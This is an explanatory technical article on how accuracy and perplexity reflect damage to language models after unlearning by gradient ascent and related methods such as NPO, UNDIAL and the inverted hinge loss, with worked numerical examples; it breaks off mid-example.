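# Measuring Utility Loss After LLM Unlearning: Chance-Level Accuracy and Exploding Perplexity

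## What do accuracy and perplexity measure in an unlearned model?

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text and store some of it nearly word for word. People sometimes want a passage removed, such as a private address or a copyrighted novel. In 2021, the South Korean chatbot Iruda produced the home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. It became the first AI system to face a lawsuit under the Personal Information Protection Act, according to *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022).

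Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer retains or reproduces the chosen material. Deleting the passage from the training data and retraining from scratch would also work, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Jang and colleagues instead ran ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text (gradient ascent), which took only a few updates to the model.

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of some text, called the forget set, without changing the model's behaviour on other text, called the retain set. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. Researchers usually can't build that second model for comparison when the models are large, so they work towards a looser goal, which is that the unlearned model should hold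 nothing from the forget set and keep everything else.

Utility is how well the model still does whatever it was not meant to forget. No test covers all of that, so researchers sample it. Some of the tested knowledge can be close to the forget set, such as general mythology when the model must forget the Harry Potter books, and some can be unrelated to it. Qiu and colleagues list perplexity and accuracy on general tests among the most common measures of utility. But Jang and colleagues reported perplexity only in an appendix, because they doubted that it suits unlearned models.

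### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the text is "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", and "blue", "green" and "clear" should get a high probability and "refrigerator" a very low one. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can produce. GPT-Neo, the family of open models that Jang and colleagues worked on, uses the tokenizer of OpenAI's older GPT-2. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT Neo* documentation.

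Suppose a model reads the sentence "The cat sat down" and each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | −1.386 |
| cat | 1/8 | −2.079 |
| sat | 1/4 | −1.386 |
| down | 1/2 | −0.693 |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the four, 1/256. Products like this become unmanageably small for longer texts, so one adds logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token, here −5.545. Perplexity turns this into an average per token, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm:

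$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$. For the cat sentence that is exp(5.545/4), or exactly 4. Lower is better. If unlearning halved all four probabilities, the perplexity would double to 8.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* explains perplexity as a branching factor and gives two boundary cases. A model that assigns probability 1 to the text has a perplexity of 1, while one that always assigns equal probability to every token in the vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size.

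The reference point for perplexity is a model that guesses uniformly, as if rolling a die with one side per token. Its perplexity equals the vocabulary size, which is 50,257 for the GPT-2 tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, point out that networks with modern random initialization give roughly uniform predictions before any training. So a model with this tokenizer that scores around 50,000 on ordinary English predicts it about as well as an untrained network. Perplexity can also go higher than the vocabulary size. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in a million has a perplexity of one million, which is much worse than uniform guessing.

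Perplexity in this sense is always computed on a fixed text written by people. Some papers instead report generated-text perplexity, a different measure in which another model scores text written by the unlearned model.

Even on the same text, perplexity depends on how it is calculated. Models can only look back over a limited amount of text, so a long document has to be split into pieces. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that GPT-2 Large scores 19.44 on one test text when the pieces don't overlap and 16.44 when each piece overlaps the last by half. Averaging over words instead of tokens also raises perplexity when some words take more than one token. A three-point difference between two papers may therefore come only from the calculation, but no way of splitting the text would explain a jump from 16 to 50,000.

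### Bits per byte

Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer. If a second tokenizer treats "sat down" as a single token, and a model gives that token probability 1/8, the whole sentence still has probability 1/256, so the two models predict it equally well. But the second model's log-likelihood is averaged over three tokens instead of four, so its perplexity is 6.35 instead of 4. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this bias of per-token perplexity against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

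Bits per byte avoids it by dividing by the length of the raw text, which is the same for everybody. One takes the negative logarithm to base 2 and divides by the number of bytes. The cat sentence costs 8 bits and, counting spaces, takes up 16 bytes, so both models score 0.5. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large training corpus of that name, gives the conversion from the average loss per token $\ell$ (the logarithm of the perplexity):

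$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

On that corpus, the GPT-2 tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte, so a uniform guess over its 50,257 tokens scores about 4.6 bits per byte. The largest GPT-2 model scored 1.05 bits per byte, or a per-token perplexity of about 12.

Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although several papers call it independent. They compared models that guess uniformly, and so have learned nothing, on the same English text. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each still differed by 0.88 bits per byte, because one of them encodes common phrases as single tokens, which lowers its bits per byte before any learning. This matters when comparing different model families, but hardly matters within a single unlearning experiment, where the models before and after unlearning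 share a tokenizer and a rise in perplexity is therefore a rise in bits per byte.

### Four tests and their floors

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. Its reference point is the chance level, the expected accuracy of uniform random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. The table shows an invented item in the style of each of four common tests, along with the score a uniform guesser would get using the GPT-2 tokenizer.

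| Test | Item in its style | Score of a uniform guesser |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | "The bridge opened in 1911 and carried two tram lines until the city closed them." The model predicts every token. | Perplexity 50,257; no accuracy |
| COPA | The candle went out. What was the cause? (1) Someone opened the window. (2) Someone painted the wall. | Accuracy 50% |
| MMLU | Which gas do plants take up for photosynthesis? (A) Nitrogen (B) Carbon dioxide (C) Helium (D) Argon | Accuracy 25% |
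| LAMBADA | "Mara had polished her father's violin every Sunday since he died. Today the case felt too light. She opened the lid, sat down on the stairs and rang her brother. 'Someone broke in,' she said, 'and they took the ___'" | Accuracy about 0%; perplexity 50,257 on the last token |

*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) introduced WikiText, a dataset of plain running text from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated Good or Featured. Its two versions, WikiText-2 and the much larger WikiText-103, use the same 60 articles for testing, about 245,000 tokens in all. WikiText has no questions or answer options, so perplexity is the only score. Perplexity depends on how well a model predicts every token, including commas and "the" as well as facts.

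COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, tests everyday causal reasoning. Each question gives a premise and asks which of two alternatives is the more plausible cause or result. According to Gordon in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, there are 1,000 questions, split equally between development and testing, and the position of the right answer is randomised so that guessing scores 50%. With only 500 test questions, a model that guesses will score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of runs, so a drop from 54% to 50% is weak evidence of a real decline.

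MMLU has 14,079 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the four letters had the highest probability as the model's choice. Other ways of picking an answer can change the score. With this many questions, a model that guesses at random should score between 24.3% and 25.7%.

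A model with no knowledge of the answers can still score outside that range. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored perfectly uniform models on MMLU and got 22.95% every time. All four letters tied, and the scoring software broke ties in favour of the first option, which is correct in 22.95% of the questions. Random guessing scores 25% on average, but a broken model that always gives the same letter may score a couple of points higher or lower.

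The same experiment shows how little of the information in a model's probabilities accuracy uses. Schaeffer and Koyejo also measured the loss of a uniform model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens on the text of MMLU's correct answers, which was around 135 bits per answer. Of these, 95.5 bits reflect how unlikely the model is to produce any of the four listed options rather than some other string of tokens. The remaining 40 reflect how unlikely it is to produce the correct option, given that it produces one of the four. Accuracy depends only on the relative probabilities of the four options, and it records only which is most probable.

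A model that scores at chance on MMLU may still work. In the 2020 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 26.0%, which is near chance, while the 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9%. Yet the smaller model predicted English text very well. It scored 0.80 bits per byte on *The Pile*, close to the larger model's 0.72, and both were well ahead of GPT-2. A score of 26% after unlearning is therefore informative only when compared with the score before unlearning. If the original model scored 27%, its score had almost no room to fall, so MMLU cannot detect the damage.

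Of the four tests, only LAMBADA measures both accuracy and perplexity. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) took passages from unpublished novels and set the task of predicting the last word. They kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole text and ten others, with three tries each, failed to guess it from the final sentence alone. About one in 25 candidates qualified, leaving 10,022 passages. Because the model may answer with any word, random guessing gives an accuracy of practically zero.

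Simple tricks can beat chance on LAMBADA, however. The missing word already appears in more than 80% of the passages, and almost half of the missing words are names. Paperno and colleagues found that picking a random capitalised word from the passage is right 7.3% of the time. An unlearned model that scores 5% on LAMBADA is above chance but may still have no reading comprehension.

The language models of 2016 did even worse than that trick, and none got more than 0.1% of the LAMBADA words right. Because accuracy could not separate the models, Paperno and colleagues also reported perplexity, which ranged from 768 for a simple word-counting model with a memory of the passage to 16,318 for a neural network. A uniform guess over their vocabulary would have scored 60,000. This is an early example of models with about the same accuracy but very different perplexities. Some had the right word among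 their better candidates, while others had it thousands of places down the list.

Among models that can do the task, those with better perplexity usually have higher accuracy. *The Pile* compares three models of identical design trained on different text. The model with the worst LAMBADA perplexity, 19.84, also had the lowest accuracy, 43.8%. Of the other two, the one with the better perplexity (11.78 against 12.78) had slightly lower accuracy (49.7% against 50.1%). These perplexities can't be compared with the 2016 figures, because they cover only the final token of each passage, while the 2016 figures are for whole words from a different vocabulary.

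## Why does lowering the likelihood of some text damage the rest?

Gradient ascent (GA), the reversed training that Jang and colleagues used, is based on the idea that if ordinary training steps put a passage into the model, the same steps taken backwards should remove it.

GA's steps don't cancel the original training steps. The model learned the passage while its weights were still changing and while it was learning from a great deal of other text, but GA starts from the finished model and uses only the forget set. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls it a basic weakness of GA that ascent on the forget set is not the inverse of the original training.

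### One update on three tokens

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for every token, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. GA lowers the log-likelihood of the forget text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, give the gradient of each term with respect to the logits. Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $p(v)$ for its probability:

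$$\frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1-p(x_t) & \text{if } v = x_t\\ -p(v) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

GA moves each logit against this gradient. It lowers the logit of the true token (the one that comes next in the forget text) in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability.

Suppose the forget text contains the address "14 Elm Street", and only three tokens can follow "Elm". The model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "Street", 0.3 to "Road" and 0.1 to "Lane". If we update the logits directly with a step size of 1, the first update lowers the logit of "Street" by 0.4 and raises those of "Road" and "Lane" by 0.3 and 0.1. After the softmax, "Road" is slightly more likely than "Street". The table shows this calculation for five updates.

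| Updates so far | "Street" (true) | "Road" | "Lane" | Loss on "Street" | Next push on the logit of "Street" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.120 | 0.82 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.640 | 0.127 | 1.46 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.828 | 0.098 | 2.61 | −0.93 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.932 | 0.053 | 4.24 | −0.99 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.975 | 0.023 | 6.11 | −1.00 |

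### Why the push does not fade

After three updates the model has more or less forgotten the address, but GA pushes harder than it did at the start. In ordinary training, the push on the true token is also 1 minus its probability, so it shrinks toward zero as the model learns. GA reverses the sign of the push but keeps its size, so the push grows as the token's probability falls and is strongest after the model has forgotten the text.

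The loss on "Street" also has no upper limit, because it is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, which can get arbitrarily close to zero. In the table, the loss soon rises by nearly 2 with every update, and it would keep rising at about that rate indefinitely. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the model can raise this loss in two ways, by lowering the logit of the target token or by raising the logits of other tokens. In the example, both happen at once.

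Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, made the same point about weights instead of logits. They found that after a simple linear classifier has unlearned an example, the GA gradient stays at a constant size, roughly that of the input, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the last one did.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis, attributes the damage to a slightly different quantity. It writes the gradient of each token's log-probability as the gradient of the probability multiplied by $1/p$, a factor it calls the inverse confidence, which grows without bound as the token becomes unlikely. This is consistent with a push on the logit that never exceeds 1, because the slope of the probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, and multiplying by $1/p$ leaves $1-p$. The factor cancels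 the flattening of the softmax near zero, which would otherwise have stopped the process.

### The squeezing effect

In the table, GA raises the logit of "Lane" at every update, yet the token's probability climbs only to 0.127 and then falls to 0.023. This happens because the logit of "Road" rises faster, and the softmax makes each token's probability depend on its logit relative to the others. The formula guarantees only that GA raises the logits of all the other tokens, although Cha and colleagues describe it as increasing their probabilities.

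Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple softmax classifier that when a negative gradient lowers the probability of one option, the most likely of the other options always gains. The rest often lose, and they lose more when the distribution is already concentrated on a few options or when the lowered option is already unlikely. In the fourth update, "Street" loses 6 percentage points and "Lane" loses 4.5, all of which goes to "Road".

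Ren and Sutherland studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Researchers had noticed that both answers became less likely. In their experiments, so did every other kind of answer they tracked. The probability had moved to the tokens that the model itself ranked first at each position. The log-likelihood of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data, faster than ordinary fine-tuning had raised that of the answers it trained on. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model with its probability so concentrated easily falls into repeating phrases.

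*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) restates the result for gradient ascent in general and lists machine unlearning as one case where it occurs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in a softmax model with no neural network and no language. The effect therefore comes from the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, and a better network architecture would not remove it.

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked this effect during unlearning. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made a small Llama model forget 20 of these authors. Before unlearning, they sampled alternative answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. Under gradient ascent (GA), the most likely alternatives became even more likely at first, as the theory predicts, but then became less likely as the updates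 wrecked the model. When asked about the professions of one author's parents, the GA model wrote the word "always" over and over.

The same study shows that squeezing can also undermine the unlearning itself, because likely alternatives to a memorised answer tend to be paraphrases of it. After being trained to forget that an author writes her books in English, one model still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

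### How the change reaches other text

The damage described so far is limited to one context. But a language model computes all its predictions from the same weights, so an update for one text also changes its predictions for other texts. If the model instead stored its predictions in a table with a separate row for every context, GA could ruin the row for "14 Elm" without changing any other row.

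Ren and Sutherland split the effect of one update into three factors. For an update on input $x_u$ with target $y_u$, the log-probabilities on some other input $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the push on the logits described on the previous pages, which depends only on the loss. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the softmax at the other input. If $\mathcal{K}$ is near zero, the update barely changes the predictions for the other input, but if $\mathcal{K}$ is large, the push affects them too, whether or not it makes sense in that context. For example, training a small handwritten-digit network on a 4 also affected its predictions for 9s, which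 look similar.

For language models, almost any two pieces of normal English are similar in this sense. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on a set of answers, the probability of unrelated English sentences that the models never trained on also rose at first, but the probability of randomly shuffled words did not. The same coupling applies when training lowers likelihood, so making a passage less likely should also make some ordinary English less likely. The passage itself is mostly ordinary English too. To make a model forget an address, GA also lowers the probability of every "the" and "lives at" around it.

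Wang and colleagues measured the spillover directly. At each update, they took the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the loss on other data. A negative result means the update makes the other predictions worse. They ran GA for about 60 updates on Llama-2-7B, with 5% of the TOFU authors as the forget set. The harm to other data followed the same curve as the forgetting and was about as large. It was worst between updates 20 and 40.

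The harm was greatest in the first third of the network's layers, which Wang and colleagues think hold general knowledge. After update 40 the effects generally subsided, but the output layer's stayed large. They suspect that this layer was only rescaling the logits to push an unbounded loss a little further. That would affect all text, since every prediction passes through the output layer.

### How the remedies change the gradient

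**Gradient difference (GD)** leaves the push on the forget set as it is and adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\text{forget}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The retain term repairs some of the damage as it happens. But it pushes the model only weakly when the model already predicts the retain text well, while the push on forgotten text is near its maximum. The retain term therefore gets stronger only as the model's predictions on the retain text get worse. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that the GA term tends to dominate. In a small synthetic classification task, Zhang and colleagues found that GA's predictions on the retain data drifted without limit even with a retain term.

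The retain set also has to cover whatever one wants to keep. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, say suitable retain data is often infeasible to find. They instead pair each forget example with similar harmless text, some of it written by another model, whose gradients shift the update away from pure ascent. On Llama-2-7B, with 1% of TOFU to forget, this raised the benchmark's utility score from 0.599 with plain GA to at most 0.606. The original model scored 0.624, so plain GA had done little harm in this test, and the result is weak evidence about whether the method prevents collapse.

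**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** changes the push itself. Zhang and colleagues started from the DPO loss and dropped the preferred answer, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight:

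$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1, so the first NPO step is identical to a GA step. As the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model, $W$ falls towards zero at a rate that depends on $\beta$. When the probability of "Street" has dropped from 0.6 to 0.002, the weight is 0.007 for $\beta = 1$ but still 0.73 for $\beta = 0.1$. In the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and the gradient is exactly that of GA. Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on TOFU, where a larger $\beta$ made NPO's effect on both kinds of data smaller and made it settle sooner.

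NPO gives a whole answer a single weight, although some of its tokens may already be forgotten and others not. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed weighted GA, which multiplies each token's loss term by that token's probability raised to a power, so that training effectively stops on each token separately as it becomes unlikely.

**The inverted hinge loss** of Cha and colleagues works with probabilities instead of their logarithms:

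$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}} = 1 + p(x_t) - \max_{v\neq x_t}p(v)$$

The loss always lies between 0 and 2. Its gradient pushes the true token down by $p(x_t)\,(1-p(x_t)+p(v^*))$, where $v^*$ is the strongest competitor. Because of the factor $p(x_t)$, this push approaches zero as the token's probability does. Most of the upward push goes to the competitor, so in an address, for example, "Road" would replace "Street" and the result would still be sensible.

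However, a bounded loss can still cause squeezing. The inverted hinge loss reaches zero only when the competitor has a probability of 1. Once "Road" has overtaken "Street", the gradient lowers "Lane" and every other token. Cha and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps the loss from diverging, but a model trained until the loss reached zero would assign all its probability to "Road".

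**UNDIAL** (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) fixes the target distribution before training. It takes the original model's logits, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the true token's logit, and applies the softmax. It then trains the model to match this distribution by ordinary loss minimisation. With $\gamma = 3$, the target for the example is 0.07 for "Street", 0.70 for "Road" and 0.23 for "Lane". "Road" is still three times as likely as "Lane", as in the original model, whereas five GA updates made it 42 times as likely.

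The push on each logit is the model's current probability minus the target probability. It is zero when the two match, and it reverses direction if the probability of "Street" falls below its target. The table compares the methods at the start and end of the GA run, treating "Street" as the whole answer. It omits GD because GD's push on the forget text is the same as GA's.

| Method | Push on "Street" at probability 0.6 | Push at probability 0.002 |
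|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.40 down | 1.00 down |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.40 down | 0.73 down |
| NPO, β = 1 | 0.40 down | 0.007 down |
| Inverted hinge loss | 0.42 down | 0.004 down |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.53 down | 0.07 up |

The more recent *BLADE* (2026) also has a definite stopping point, but it raises the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, and *BLADE*'s gradient is exactly zero once entropy passes a threshold set below that maximum. In the three-token example, GA instead lowers entropy from 0.90 to 0.13.

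### How fast do models collapse?

Zhang and colleagues compared GA and NPO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors over ten passes through the forget set. They measured the benchmark's utility score and tested statistically whether the unlearned model resembles one never trained on those authors. A p-value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting.

With 1% of the data to forget, GA's forgetting score peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically. With 5% or 10%, the score never reached 0.05 before plunging. In the 5% run, utility quickly dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. Adding a retain term to GA didn't keep the forgetting score from falling. One could stop GA early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

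NPO's forgetting score levelled off after several passes and stayed there. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term forgot meaningfully and kept most of the model's utility. With a heavier retain term, it could even forget 90% and keep a utility score above 0.55.

Their theory explains part of the difference. For a two-class logistic model whose forget examples hardly overlap, they proved that GA moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of updates, while NPO moves them in proportion to its logarithm. Ten times as many updates move the weights ten times as far under GA, but in the long run only a fixed distance further under NPO. A language model is much more complicated than this, and the theorem doesn't establish how far the weights can move before the model is damaged, or that NPO ever stops moving them.

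Dong and colleagues trained on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark, and measured how far the model's predictions were from those of two reference models, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. GA collapsed quickly. NPO at first barely changed on the forget set, then unlearned briefly before it also collapsed. UNDIAL approached both references and stayed close to them.

These curves come from a paper that proposes a competing method and describes NPO as very sensitive to its settings, so a better-tuned run might have lasted longer. The curves don't contradict the TOFU results, because logarithmic growth has no upper limit and Zhang and colleagues got their best scores with a retain term and a limited number of passes.

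*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the push to lower an answer's likelihood fades during training, unlearning can be incomplete. The paper compared 14 unlearning methods, most of them variants of NPO, on three sizes of Llama 3. In 41 of 42 cases, the answers meant to be forgotten remained more competitive with the alternatives than in a model that had never seen them. For NPO and similar losses, the explanation is that the push fades while training on the retain set continues to support the old answers.

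Yin and colleagues then added a term that lowers a token's probability without weakening as the token becomes unlikely. It suppressed the answers much further, but the average TOFU utility score on the smallest model fell from 0.27 to 0.11. MMLU accuracy held up better, staying within 0.03 of its previous value for 11 of the 14 methods at the two larger model sizes. Under plain GA, which also doesn't weaken as tokens become unlikely, the model lost its utility within tens of updates.

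## Why can accuracy settle near chance while perplexity keeps rising?

Suppose a two-option test asks whether "Street" or "Road" follows "14 Elm". The table extends the earlier calculation to ten updates of gradient ascent (GA) and shows accuracy and perplexity on this one question.

| Updates so far | Probability of "Street" | Higher-ranked option | Accuracy | Perplexity on "Street" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
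| 0 | 0.600 | Street | 1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.438 | Road | 0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.002 | Road | 0 | 450 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | Road | 0 | 9 million |

Accuracy reaches its minimum after one update, when the two options are still almost tied. Perplexity has barely changed by then, but it has no upper limit, and each update after the fifth multiplies it by about seven.

### From probabilities to a choice

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues trace how multiple-choice accuracy comes out of a model's log-likelihoods. The scorer exponentiates the log-likelihood of each option to get its probability, then divides by the total for all the listed options:

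$$p_{\text{choices}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

The option with the largest share is the model's choice, and the question counts as 1 or 0.

Suppose the right answer to an MMLU question is B, and the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05. Unlearning then divides all four by a million. Because they shrink by the same factor, B keeps its 63% share of their total, and the question still counts as correct. But perplexity on the token "B" rises from 1.67 to 1.67 million. If the model wrote its own answer, it would produce one of the four letters less than once in a million attempts.

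Accuracy can also change while perplexity stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a four-option question where the correct answer has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6. Perplexity on the correct answer is 2.5 in both cases.

They also checked how much this matters in practice, using five families of ordinary models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between a model's score and the amount of computation used to train it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. When the correct answer's probability was divided by the total probability of all the options, only 40% of the questions had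 a correlation that high. Scoring only whether the model's top choice was correct weakened the relationship further. The correlations fell because the probability of the wrong options could vary by many orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct one.

A small change in the logits can therefore lower accuracy a lot. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that minor updates near a model's output can sharply reduce accuracy even when its internal representations are largely intact.

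### Why accuracy levels off

A single question can drop to zero, but the average over a multiple-choice test usually stops near chance. Suppose a model is so damaged that its choices have no connection with the right answers. Let $q_k$ be the share of questions on which it picks option $k$, and $r_k$ the share on which option $k$ is correct. Its expected accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k q_k\, r_k$$

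If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, every $r_k$ is 1/4 and the sum is 1/4, however often the model picks each letter. A model that always picks D scores 25%, and so does one that picks at random. Further damage can change which letters the model picks most often, but even on MMLU, where the positions are slightly uneven, this moves the score by only a couple of points.

When the model can answer with any token, accuracy levels off at zero rather than at chance. Xu and colleagues put Yi-6B through 100 successive GA removal requests at several learning rates. Its token accuracy on the retain text fell from 65.5% to 6.2% at one learning rate and to 0.0% at another six times higher. Both models looked ruined, and their accuracies were too close to zero to show much difference between them. But after brief fine-tuning on the forget texts, the first recovered to 65.0% and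 the second only to 1.8%. The second model's internal activations had moved about 14 times as far from those of the original.

### One ruined token in a hundred

A few tokens can dominate perplexity but not accuracy. If a model has a perplexity of 20 on a 100-token text and the probability it assigns to one typical token falls from 1/20 to $10^{-30}$, the loss on that token rises from 3.0 to 69.1. The average loss rises from 3.00 to 3.66, and the perplexity from 20 to 39. The other 99 predictions are unchanged, so next-token accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

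More generally, if a fraction $f$ of the tokens falls to probability $\varepsilon$ and the rest keep a perplexity of $P$, the new perplexity is $P^{1-f}\varepsilon^{-f}$.

| Damage to the 100-token text | New perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 token falls to $10^{-30}$ | 39 |
| Every token becomes half as likely | 40 |
| 2 tokens fall to $10^{-30}$ | 75 |
| 10 tokens fall to $10^{-30}$ | 14,800 |
| 12 tokens fall to $10^{-30}$ | 55,600 |

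The first two rows have almost the same value, although one model fails catastrophically in one place and the other is slightly worse everywhere. Telling them apart would require the losses on individual tokens.

### Three kinds of damage

Three different things can happen to a model's predictions. In the invented example below, the correct next token is "piano" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, so a model that guesses uniformly has a perplexity of 4.

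| Token | Original | Flattening | Reordering | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| piano (true) | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.0001 |
| flute | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.9980 |
| drum | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.0010 |
| harp | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.0009 |
| **Perplexity on "piano"** | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 10,000 |
| **Top choice correct?** | Yes | Yes | No | No |

**Flattening** makes the probabilities more even but keeps their order. It raises perplexity and leaves the top choice alone.

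**Reordering** changes which tokens rank above which. It can cost accuracy while adding little to perplexity, as it does here.

**Confident error** puts nearly all the probability on wrong tokens and gives the true token less than a uniform guess would. Only this one of the three can make perplexity explode.

The three can occur together, and the damage to a model can vary by context. In confident error, the model always gives some other token a higher probability than the true one, but the order of a few listed options can stay the same. In the MMLU example, the four letters kept their order even though almost all the probability went to other tokens.

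Jang and colleagues suspected that gradient ascent (GA) mainly flattens the model's output distribution. The squeezing effect suggests that GA instead makes the model confidently wrong. In the "Elm Street" calculation, GA lowered the entropy of the predictions, whereas flattening would have raised it.

Xu and colleagues also tested an unlearning method that trains the model on random labels, which should push its predictions towards a uniform distribution. At their highest learning rate, token accuracy fell to 0.0% on both the forget and the retain text after 100 unlearning requests. Flattening the predictions without changing the ranking of tokens would have left accuracy at its original 78.9% and 65.5%, so the ranking must have changed too.

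### When flattening changes an answer

The standard way to flatten a distribution is to divide every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. As *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes for classifiers, a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and as $T$ grows they all approach $1/V$, where $V$ is the number of classes, or the vocabulary size for a language model. The top prediction never changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature is the only linear rescaling of the logits that always preserves the top prediction.

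Flattening the probability distribution therefore doesn't change accuracy on a test that compares single tokens, such as the letters A to D, unless it makes the letters tie. A clear fall in accuracy on such a test is evidence that the model now ranks the tokens differently.

Options of several tokens are different. Suppose a COPA-style question asks why a candle went out, and the options are "Wind entered" and "Rain stopped", with two tokens each. For the first token, the model gives "Wind" a probability of 0.6 and "Rain" 0.4. After "Wind", it gives "entered" 0.5 and each of 50 other verbs 0.01. After "Rain", it gives "stopped" 0.6 and "fell" 0.4.

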